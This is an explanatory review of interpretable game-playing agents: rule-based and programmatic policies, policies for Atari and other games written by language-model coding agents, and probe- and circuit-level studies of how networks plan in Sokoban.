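The rule is easy to read, but the policy also depends on the weights. In the game Loot, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight fixed at 1, the score fell to 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who read only the rules would miss much of what makes the agent successful. The researchers also labeled actions with purposes, such as "right, to the key," to make the rules clearer. Training determined only how strongly each rule counts.

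On Atari, NUDGE scored higher than DQN in Asterix and about the same in Freeway, but experts supplied the candidate rules for these games. In any game, NUDGE can only use the facts in its vocabulary, such as "close by" or "to the right of," so it can't learn a strategy based on anything else.

*BlendRL (2024)* combines weighted rules with a neural network, and a second set of rules determines which one controls the agent. For Seaquest, it learned the rule "go up if the air is low," with a weight of 0.21. If air runs low while a shark is close, this rule may have little effect, and so may not explain why the submarine surfaces. The network probably controls the agent in that case, because a nearby enemy favors the network with a weight of 0.98, while low air favors the readable rules with a weight of only 0.02.

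Decision trees can be softened in a similar way. At each question, the calculation follows both branches instead of choosing one, and weights them by how clearly the answer is yes or no. This lets training adjust the questions gradually. Turning the soft branches back into ordinary yes-or-no questions afterward makes the tree easier to read but may change how it plays. Carvalho and colleagues note that a language developed by Qiu and Zhu (2022) amounts to oblique decision trees, in which a question can test a weighted sum of several measurements.

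Hu and colleagues trained trees of this kind for factory scheduling without using gradients. They changed the structure by random mutation and tuned the numbers by repeated trials. One tree has just two questions and three possible actions, but its first question is whether

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where each abbreviation stands for a measurement, such as the share of machines that are free (AM). A person can check any decision with a calculator, but predicting one at a glance is much harder.

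### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Researchers often claim that programs generalize better than networks to situations not seen in training. In the racing simulator TORCS, Verma and colleagues' programs completed four new tracks on which the networks crashed. Trivedi and colleagues moved their Karel programs from grids 8 or 12 squares wide to grids of 100 by 100, and the StairClimber and Maze programs still scored 1.00. In Maze, a network restricted to the same yes-or-no tests as the program fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

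The original Karel results were already mixed. On the larger grids, the programs' scores fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on TopOff and from 0.45 to 0 on Harvester. Some of the networks' low scores also didn't measure generalization. The main network took the whole grid as input and couldn't accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch on the large grids, where it failed to learn.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the gap came from the networks' training and inputs. They suspected that the TORCS networks crashed on new tracks because they had learned to drive too fast. The original reward was

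β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

with β = 1. V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the center line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalize drifting sideways and driving away from the center. The researchers reduced β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable relative to the penalties. The table gives average lap times and, in parentheses, the share of cautious networks that completed each new track.

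| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (100%) |

So the cautious reward made it possible for networks to generalize in this task, and on the last three tracks they were faster than the program. But training was still unreliable, and the percentages include only the networks that learned to finish their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that if their search found faster programs, those would crash on new tracks, but they didn't test this.

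For Karel, the researchers gave a simple network the same tests a program can use, plus the robot's last action. These tests cover only the squares around the robot, whereas the main network in the original study received the whole grid. The last action matters because the surrounding squares can look the same whether the robot is climbing or descending the stairs. Each entry below gives the score on the small grid, then on the large one.

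| Task | LEAPS program | Network with tests and last action |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The network did at least as well as the programs in every task. The earlier network, given the same tests, had a more complex memory instead of the last action and often failed to learn even the small grids. Performance therefore depends on both the input and how easy the network is to train. A network that receives the whole grid can learn patterns that happen to hold in small mazes. If it receives only the neighboring squares, it has to learn something like "follow the right-hand wall," which works in a maze of any size.

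The restricted input also makes the network much easier to understand. Karel's tests amount to four independent yes-or-no facts, because "a marker is here" and "no marker is here" are opposites. With five possible last actions, the network can receive only 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs after the first step. Running it on all 80 would give its complete policy as a table. At least in Karel, much of the readability that people attribute to programs may come from the choice of inputs.

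When the number of enemies in GetOut increased from one to five, NUDGE's rules scored 3.60, while a neural network scored −20.88, close to random play. This gap may partly reflect a difference in inputs. The rules used relations such as "the enemy is close," whereas the network's inputs included the objects' coordinates and speeds. A fairer test would give the network the same relations.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a less clear result in a parking task, where a car has to leave a space between two others. They trained agents on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units and tested them on narrower gaps of 11 to 12. The readable policies were small state machines, which switch between steering commands when simple conditions are met. Their average success rate fell from 26 to 16 percent, while DQN's fell much further, from 86 to 18 percent, but remained slightly higher. Two of the 30 state machines and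 none of the 15 DQN networks solved all 100 test cases.

The researchers argue that better tests would require skills that are hard for networks to learn, such as keeping an orderly list of places still to visit. They built a maze with so few walls that following a wall no longer works. A network with memory scored only 0.09 on 20-by-20 mazes. A search that used a language model to write Python produced breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest squares before farther ones. This program scored 1.00 on both the 20-by-20 mazes and 100-by-100 ones. The network never learned the small mazes, so these results don't show that it generalizes badly. The comparison also favors the program, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, and the language model's training data probably included this well-known algorithm.

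## What happens when a language model writes the policy as code?

Evolution and hill climbing change a program more or less at random, because a score doesn't show which line is at fault. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of code, can read the record of a failed game and propose a specific repair. The model takes no part in play once it has written the program, so the agent's policy is ordinary code even though an opaque network wrote it.

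### Breakout, one edit at a time

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, calls this approach heuristic learning. Weng used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a language model (here GPT-5.4) edit files and run programs. When Weng simply asked it for a strategy that solves Breakout, the result was mediocre. Weng then asked it to maintain a loop:

1. Try the actions and inspect what the game returns.
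2. Write detectors that find the objects.
3. Write a policy and play full games with it.
4. Log the scores and record videos.
5. Use the logs and videos to work out why the policy failed.
6. Edit the policy, simplify the code and check that nothing has become worse.

In Breakout, the agent located the ball, paddle and bricks by color, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that matched their positions. Its first policy scored 99. A revision that predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there soon scored 387, close to DQN's 401. But the video showed the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. The DQN agents that Zahavy and colleagues studied had a similar weakness when few bricks were left.

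Three edits produced the remaining gains:

- From 387 to 507: After 1,024 steps without a point, the new code shifts the paddle's target by 12 pixels to one side, then to the other, then by 6 pixels each way. The ball hits a different part of the paddle and leaves its loop.
- From 507 to 839: The paddle had been overshooting fast balls that were already low. The new code aims three steps ahead of such a ball instead of six.
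- From 839 to 864: Late in the game, the sideways shift was pulling the paddle away from the ball. Once the policy has scored 432 points by clearing the first wall, the new code shrinks the shift during the ball's last eight steps. It also adds 2 pixels to the paddle's estimated position to allow for a delay in its movement.

The maximum score is 864, and the final policy reached it in all three test games. In simplified form, the policy reads:

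```
if the ball is falling toward the paddle:
    target = predicted landing point + shift
else if the ball is low and falling fast:
    target = ball's position 3 steps from now
else:
    target = ball's position 6 steps from now

shift = 0 normally
        +12, −12, +6, −6 pixels in turn if no recent points
        fading to 0 as the ball arrives, after the first wall
```

Weng also published settings that switch off the later mechanisms. With the same random seed, these settings reproduce the scores of 387, 507 and 839, so anyone can check what each edit contributed. Switching off a mechanism is an intervention on the policy itself, and is much easier to interpret than changing a few of a network's weights.

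Even when every number is in the code, it can be unclear why an edit works. Under the last edit, a 12-pixel shift falls to 6 pixels when the ball is four steps away and to 0 at contact. If the paddle always reached its target exactly, it would meet the ball in the middle and the shift would have no effect. The shift may work because the policy tolerates an error of 3 pixels, so the paddle's direction of approach affects where it hits the ball. This explanation would need to be tested.

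The agent later replaced the memory readings with detectors that use only the screen. This version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of its own play, but it reused a strategy the agent had already worked out with access to memory.

### All 57 Atari games

Weng then ran the same procedure on all 57 games, three times with the screen as input and three times with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs without human hints. The instructions prohibited the agent from training a network or reading the game's source code, and required it to simplify its code after every new best score.

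After 1 million steps, the coding agent's median human-normalized score was 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, well above neural networks trained with PPO at the same point. The networks had overtaken it by the end of the comparison. Two standard versions of PPO reached medians of 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million steps, while the coding agent had reached 0.81 from images and 0.59 from memory at about 9.7 million. Counting only the best of the six runs for each game raises the coding agent's median to 1.18, but choosing runs after seeing their scores gives it an advantage.

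The median hides large differences between games:

| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| Both far above the human reference | Boxing, Breakout, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Krull |
| Code relatively strong | Asterix, Bowling, Centipede, James Bond, Skiing, Tennis |
| PPO much stronger | Assault, Atlantis, Road Runner, Star Gunner, Up'n Down, Video Pinball |

Some of the games in the middle row may reward simple routines. In Centipede, an evolved program did well by giving one fixed command, and a Bowling agent could ignore the screen. Tennis is more surprising because small decision trees copied from a network had failed at it.

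Sticky actions were off in all 342 runs, so some of the scores may come from memorized action sequences. The step counts leave out the computing the coding agent needed to read logs, watch videos and write code. GPT-5.4's training data also probably included a good deal about these famous games, while the PPO networks started with random weights. The results therefore show that the agent needed little practice, but not that it needed fewer resources overall.

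Montezuma's Revenge shows why the missing sticky actions matter. One run scored 400 points, as many as the subtask planners earned in the first room. But its policy was a fixed route of 86 macro-actions, or short blocks of joystick moves, that took 1,769 steps and made almost no use of the screen. A person can read the whole route, but it contains no rule for when to jump over the skull, only the moves that happened to work. Weng presents this result as a limit of the method and suggests that such games need programs with memory, search and ways to recover from mistakes.

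### Other Atari policies in Python

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a more structured version of the loop in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*. People divide the policy into functions, such as one that predicts the ball's path and one that chooses the action, and describe what each should do. The policy then plays a short stretch of the game, using OCAtari's object lists as input. A language model uses an execution trace (a detailed record of this play) and a written comment on the score to rewrite the functions.

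The table gives scores and, in parentheses, training times.

| Game | Python policy | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.7 |

The time savings depend on the baseline. Kuang and colleagues point out that a highly optimized system running 32 games in parallel can score about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes.

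The policy's score also depended on the feedback the language model received. In Pong, the best policy scored 7 when the model received only the rewards from traces of 400 steps, and 21 when it also received the score from a full game. The model inferred some facts that the researchers had deliberately left out, such as the exact position of the right wall in Breakout. But the researchers had supplied a function for aiming at valuable bricks and forming tunnels, so a tunnel strategy in the finished code isn't entirely the model's discovery.

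*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to eight games and gave the neural baselines the same object lists. Finding the best code policy typically took 8 minutes, compared with 292 for DQN and 219 for PPO. However, the code policies' median score was about 44 percent of the human level, while DQN reached 72 percent and PPO 108 percent. Longer traces helped in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while updating the code after every action worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. A person therefore still has to choose a suitable setup for each game.

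A small change to the code can have a large effect. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write policies for six Atari games. One Pong policy steered the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model read the record of the game and changed the target:

target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

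If the ball is at row 60 and moving down 2 rows per step, the paddle now heads for row 70. The model also reduced the tolerance around the target from 8 pixels to 4. In the next game, the score rose from −8 to 18.

Of the 360 games that Ahmed and colleagues recorded, 72 percent scored below the best earlier game in the same run, so the system had to save its best program. All the programs ran without crashing, but many revisions replaced a good rule with a worse one. The researchers report the best single game in each run, which may reflect luck. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of learning, avoids the problem by using hidden games to select and score the final version.

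### Competing with programs written by people

A language model that writes a game-playing program can be compared more directly with people who write programs for the same game than with a person using a joystick, the usual human reference on Atari. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, AAArena, built from 12 games in an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University. The opponents are 1,920 programs that people entered over the years. An AI agent reads the rules, writes a program, chooses opponents to test it against, studies the replays and revises the code. It can request 128 individual opponents and 16 rankings against the full set.

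Seven combinations of a language model and a coding tool took part. Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code came first in six of the twelve games, and no system came first in the rest. The table shows the best rank any system reached.

| Game | Separate rules | Human programs | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 219 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 308 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 312 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 347 | 112 | 1 |
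| AntWar | 368 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 426 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 439 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 461 | 197 | 10 |
| Miracle | 581 | 253 | 6 |
| Dorado | 616 | 323 | 2 |
| LOTA | 684 | 200 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | 1,008 | 191 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues link the weaker results to longer rules. But the games that no system won also had about twice as many human programs on average (213 compared with 107), so the systems faced more competition for first place. The number of rules is also a poor measure of difficulty, since Go has only 125 by the same count.

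More practice helped little. When the researchers tripled the budget of one model, GLM-5.3, in four games where it had done poorly, its rank improved from 26 to 19 in Miracle and from 9 to 6 in AntWar2, but stayed the same in Generals and LOTA. Replays of matches between human-written programs were sometimes more useful than the model's own games. Using only those replays, it reached rank 15 in a separate Miracle run.

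Dorado is a good example of how readable such a learning process can be. Each player sends heroes to mine gold, which pays for more heroes and upgrades. Sending several heroes to one mine doesn't multiply the yield, so GLM-5.3 added a penalty for crowding and raised it from 600 to 2,000 and then to 5,000. It also changed the program to stop counting dead miners and to track when each mine was open, and the program rose to rank 14. Upgrading two main heroes instead of spreading the gold took it to rank 3, and a rule for limited counterattacks took it to rank 2. Other ideas, such as a team of four heroes, dropped it to rank 43 or lower, and GLM-5.3 restored the earlier version. Training a network doesn't produce a comparable list of ideas that someone can check against the matches.

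### Newer models and harder inputs

Weng tested only GPT-5.4 on Atari. Later experiments with other models on different tasks suggest that better models write better policies. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) applied the method to 13 simulated fluid-control problems. The programs matched or beat the best neural policy on ten of them with the same amount of simulation. The researchers compared four models on seven of the problems, using a scale based on the neural policies' scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.13, Claude Fable 5 0.98, Claude Opus 4.7 0.88 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.50. The coding agent itself cost about $12 per problem with GPT-5.5.

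In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote policies for cooperative games, and the researchers paired programs from separate runs that had never played together. In the card game Yokai, with nine cards and perfect memory, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 and those by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 4.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best earlier method scored 4.8. Another group had found that programs by older models such as GPT-5.2 cooperated badly even in simple games, but those models wrote each program in a single attempt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the agents test and revise their code.

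Most of these programs receive a ready-made description of the game. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave the program only screenshots of a game that kept running while it decided. Across 170 tasks in 34 games, programs written by Qwen3.8-27B achieved 47.8 percent of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.9 percent for a small neural controller. However, the programs' results came from the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the controller had only one longer attempt. Still, on a subset of 31 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did better in 20 by writing a program than by choosing the moves itself.

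### Is the code easy to understand?

In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) proposed a way to measure how interpretable a program is. People often assume that a policy is interpretable because it is a program, but the researchers noted that nobody had tested this systematically. In their method, one language model explains the program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. Programs that the researchers had deliberately made confusing scored lower than the originals. The measure is easy to run, but a model might rebuild a program from a line-by-line description that would not help a person predict how the program plays.

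Machine-written code also tends to grow. Kuang and colleagues measured their policies before and after optimization. "Paths" here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the code. Code without branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1.

| Game | Lines at the start | Lines in the best version | Paths at the start | Paths in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
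| Pong | 49 | 131 | 2 | 16 |
| Breakout | 95 | 125 | 5 | 24 |
| Space Invaders | 117 | 146 | 20 | 28 |

These programs are still short enough to read in one sitting, but longer projects could become much harder to follow. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which studies coding agents on general programming tasks, found that they tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of creating separate ones, so complexity accumulates in a few functions that are already complicated. Weng warns that a system becomes "a big ball of mud" if it keeps adding rules without simplifying them.

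Length alone is a poor guide to how easy code is to maintain. Weng points out that 500 lines in well-separated parts can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. Giving the agent feedback on its code's complexity also helps. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received a report on the complexity of each function they had changed. They then put less of the complexity into complicated functions, and their code remained just as correct.

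Some policies are hard to predict even when their code is tidy. Weng's program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, combines a readable walking rhythm with a search. At every step, it tries dozens of small corrections in a physics simulator and uses the one with the best predicted result. The search helped raise the score from about 3,160 to more than 6,000. Someone who understands from the code how the program chooses a correction still has to run the simulator to find out which one it will use.

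People can also misread a simple formula. One of the controllers that Garnier and colleagues examined adjusts jets under a thin liquid film, based on the shape of the waves coming toward them. It calculates

shape = mean − 0.58 × slope + 0.92 × curvature − 0.23 × last value

and responds 11 steps later, roughly when the wave arrives. The researchers conclude that curvature contributes most. But the mean has a larger coefficient, 1, and a term's contribution also depends on how much the measurement varies. To find out which term matters most, they would have to remove each one and run the controller again, which is easy to do with code.

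The agent's own notes may be misleading too. Chirra and colleagues required their agents to record the idea behind each revision, its test results and the reason for keeping or rejecting it. These notes help a reader find the purpose of a rule, but the test results are better evidence than the reasons, because the language model wrote the reasons and may have been wrong about why a change worked.

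Even a perfectly clear program explains only how that program plays. Weng's Breakout program, for example, had a setting for the tunnels that strong neural agents dig, but the coding agent set it to zero in the versions that scored 387, 507 and 839. Someone who used this code to explain how a neural network plays Breakout would miss one of the network's main strategies. To explain a network, the coding agent would have to revise its program to match the network's moves rather than to raise the score.

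## Can a game-playing network's internal computation be read?

A copy that imitates a network can play well while following a different rule. To find the network's own rule, researchers can study its activity, the numbers its units compute between receiving the screen and choosing a move. Zahavy and colleagues clustered this activity in DQN and then had to guess what each cluster meant. Researchers can also start with a guess about what the network represents and test it.

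### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity. The full method has four steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as the direction in which the agent will go next, and label many recorded game states with the right answer.
2. Train the probe on the network's activity in those states. For each possible answer k, a linear probe computes the score wₖ · g, where g is the list of activity values and wₖ a list of learned weights. It picks the answer with the highest score.
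3. Train a second probe on the raw screen as a baseline. If it does just as well, the first probe's success says little about the network.
4. Add wₖ to the activity while the agent plays, and check whether the agent now behaves as if k were the right answer.

For example, suppose the activity is (2, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right." The scores are 1 and −1, so the probe's answer is "left." Adding the weights for "right" to the activity changes it to (1, 2), which reverses the scores. If the agent then turns right, the network was using the information that the probe reads.

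The fourth step matters because probes detect correlations, not causes, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. A network's activity can contain information that has no effect on its moves. Probes also need suitable data and a well-defined concept, so they can't find a concept nobody thought to look for.

### Two earlier cases

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited a network without using probes in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with enemies, traps and a coin. They used their analysis to edit the network so that it no longer responded to particular hazards, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. They also proposed that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. CoinRun continually generates new levels, while an Atari game usually starts the same way.

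*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values laid out like the maze. The researchers saw that high values in 11 of these channels followed the cheese's position. Setting one of the 32,768 values to 5.5 often sent the agent toward the matching place in the maze.

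This control was only partial. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still. The network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

### A network that seems to plan

The most detailed studies concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the player loses the level, so a good player has to think many moves ahead.

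In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on this game with ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Its core has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. It solved 99 percent of the test levels in the easiest set.

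The network also did better with more time. When Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait at the start of a level while the network kept running, the agents solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version with 1.29 million weights and measured a net gain of 4.7 percentage points from six waiting steps. About 6.9 percent of all levels went from unsolved to solved, while 2.2 percent went from solved to unsolved.

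We expect extra time to help a planner, but it might also help a set of rules of thumb that takes several passes to settle, so we can't use the scores to tell the two apart.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store it square by square, and trained probes for two concepts, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square. Either concept can also have the value "never." The researchers could label a state only after the level ended, because the labels depend on what the agent did later.

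"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be accurate without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the scores for box pushes, using the network's second layer:

| Probe's input | Up | Down | Left | Right |
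|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network activity at the square | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Raw board at the square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Network activity in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Raw board in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square reveals almost nothing about where a box will go. The 3-by-3 baseline is fairer, but it still leaves out most of the board, while the network's activity at one square can reflect all of it. The gap shows that the network has combined information from a wider area into a forecast of its own moves, but not how it arrived at that forecast.

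When the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes form tick by tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target, but that push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, two routes ended at the same target until one switched to a free target.

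Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The comparison rests on selected examples, many of them in levels the researchers designed to make the routes easy to see. In a broader test of 1,000 episodes, they made the agent wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, and the probes' forecasts of its later moves became more accurate during the wait. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as the probes began to work well.

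### Changing the plan

To test whether the forecasts affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, both for the probe's weights and for random weights of similar size.

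| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the activity along the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. Results varied greatly from one random set to the next. The trained probes still did much better, especially in the third layer.

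In a harder test in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used standard levels from the most difficult set and edited the activity at a single square. Edits made with the box probe changed the next move as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, compared with only 7.1 percent for the agent probe, even though the agent probe predicted the agent's path fairly well (F1 score of 0.72). A probe can therefore be a good predictor but of little use for changing behavior, and the route of the boxes seems to matter most in this network.

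Many of the failed edits would have trapped a box. The box probe's success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The agent also tended to return to a better route once they stopped editing, which suggests that the network keeps recomputing its plan.

The same study examined why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The researchers suspected that circling gives the network time to work out its plan. When they made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with waits of the same length, and in at least 60 percent of levels the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. This is strong evidence that the agent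 circles to gain planning time, because the waits provide the same computing time without the walking.

### From probes to the wiring

A probe can reveal a plan without revealing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many store the plan directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

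The connections between these channels extend the routes. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. In simplified form, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The layers that process the image activate the "right" channel at the box, in column 2, and just before the target, in column 5.
2. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, copies activity one square forward, from column 2 to column 3. Another copies it one square backward, from column 5 to column 4.
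3. Columns 2 to 5 are now all active, which amounts to the instruction "push right four times."

Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a blocked route. This erases the route, so an alternative can form.

When two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Setting the connections between two such channels to zero confirmed this, because both routes then stayed active. The network also favors short routes without its channels needing to measure length. Routes grow by only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first.

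This helps settle a disagreement about whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans, estimate the value of each and pick the best, because they couldn't find any such values. Bush and colleagues saw what looked like the evaluation of alternatives. Both observations fit the wiring, in which fragments of routes compete square by square and the network never scores a complete plan.

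| Channels | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths of boxes | 20 |
| Paths of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| Next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three rows are the 59 "path channels." When the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The network therefore relies mostly on the path channels for long-term memory, but the other channels also contribute, and more than a fifth of all channels remain unexplained.

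Editing the path channels directly also worked better than editing along a probe's direction. The success rate was 86.3 percent for the box channels, compared with 82.5 percent for the box probe. It was 53.2 percent for the agent channels, compared with 20.7 percent for the agent probe. The researchers attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

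The best evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism is that they could improve it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its internal representations of longer routes tended to fade. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 kept these representations stable, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their reverse-engineering as partial. They analyzed one network in detail and found the main mechanisms in four others with the same design. Getting this far took three studies and a great deal of manual inspection, even though the network plays only one puzzle game on a small grid. The network's design helped, because its channels preserve the layout of the board throughout.

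### Looking for concepts without naming them first

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to turn each list of the game-playing network's activity values into a much longer list, almost all zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. Ideally, each entry in the longer list, called a feature, stands for one thing the game-playing network tracks, so researchers can find concepts they didn't think to look for. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied the technique to chess.

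*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent puts shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. The rule was one of two, and no shape belonged in the same bucket under both. The agent often played sensibly, trying one rule and switching to the other if the first move failed.

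One feature was active mainly at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the two rules, and it succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent trying out a rule. Another feature was active when the agent correctly put squares into bucket 2.

The overall scores are less impressive than they look. Taken together, the selected features for the four buckets were active every time the agent chose the matching bucket, but when they were active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 percent of the time. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, so its features could be expected to reflect the chosen bucket. They analyzed recorded activity without changing it, so they did not test whether the agent uses these features.

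In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that each interpretable feature they found with sparse autoencoders was already present in an individual channel of the network. For the agent's next move, the features' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points lower than the channels'. This result may be specific to this network, whose channels are unusually easy to read. But *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that in other recent evaluations, sparse autoencoder features also did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting concepts. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies robots, cautions that a policy's activity may not separate into clean concepts at all.

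### What about Atari?

Very little of this work concerns Atari agents, and no published study appears to describe an Atari network's computation in comparable detail. Guez and colleagues trained their design on five Atari games but reported only scores. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probe results for Mini PacMan, a simplified grid version of Pac-Man. Researchers have probed AlphaZero for chess concepts, but chess, like Sokoban, has a board of distinct squares.

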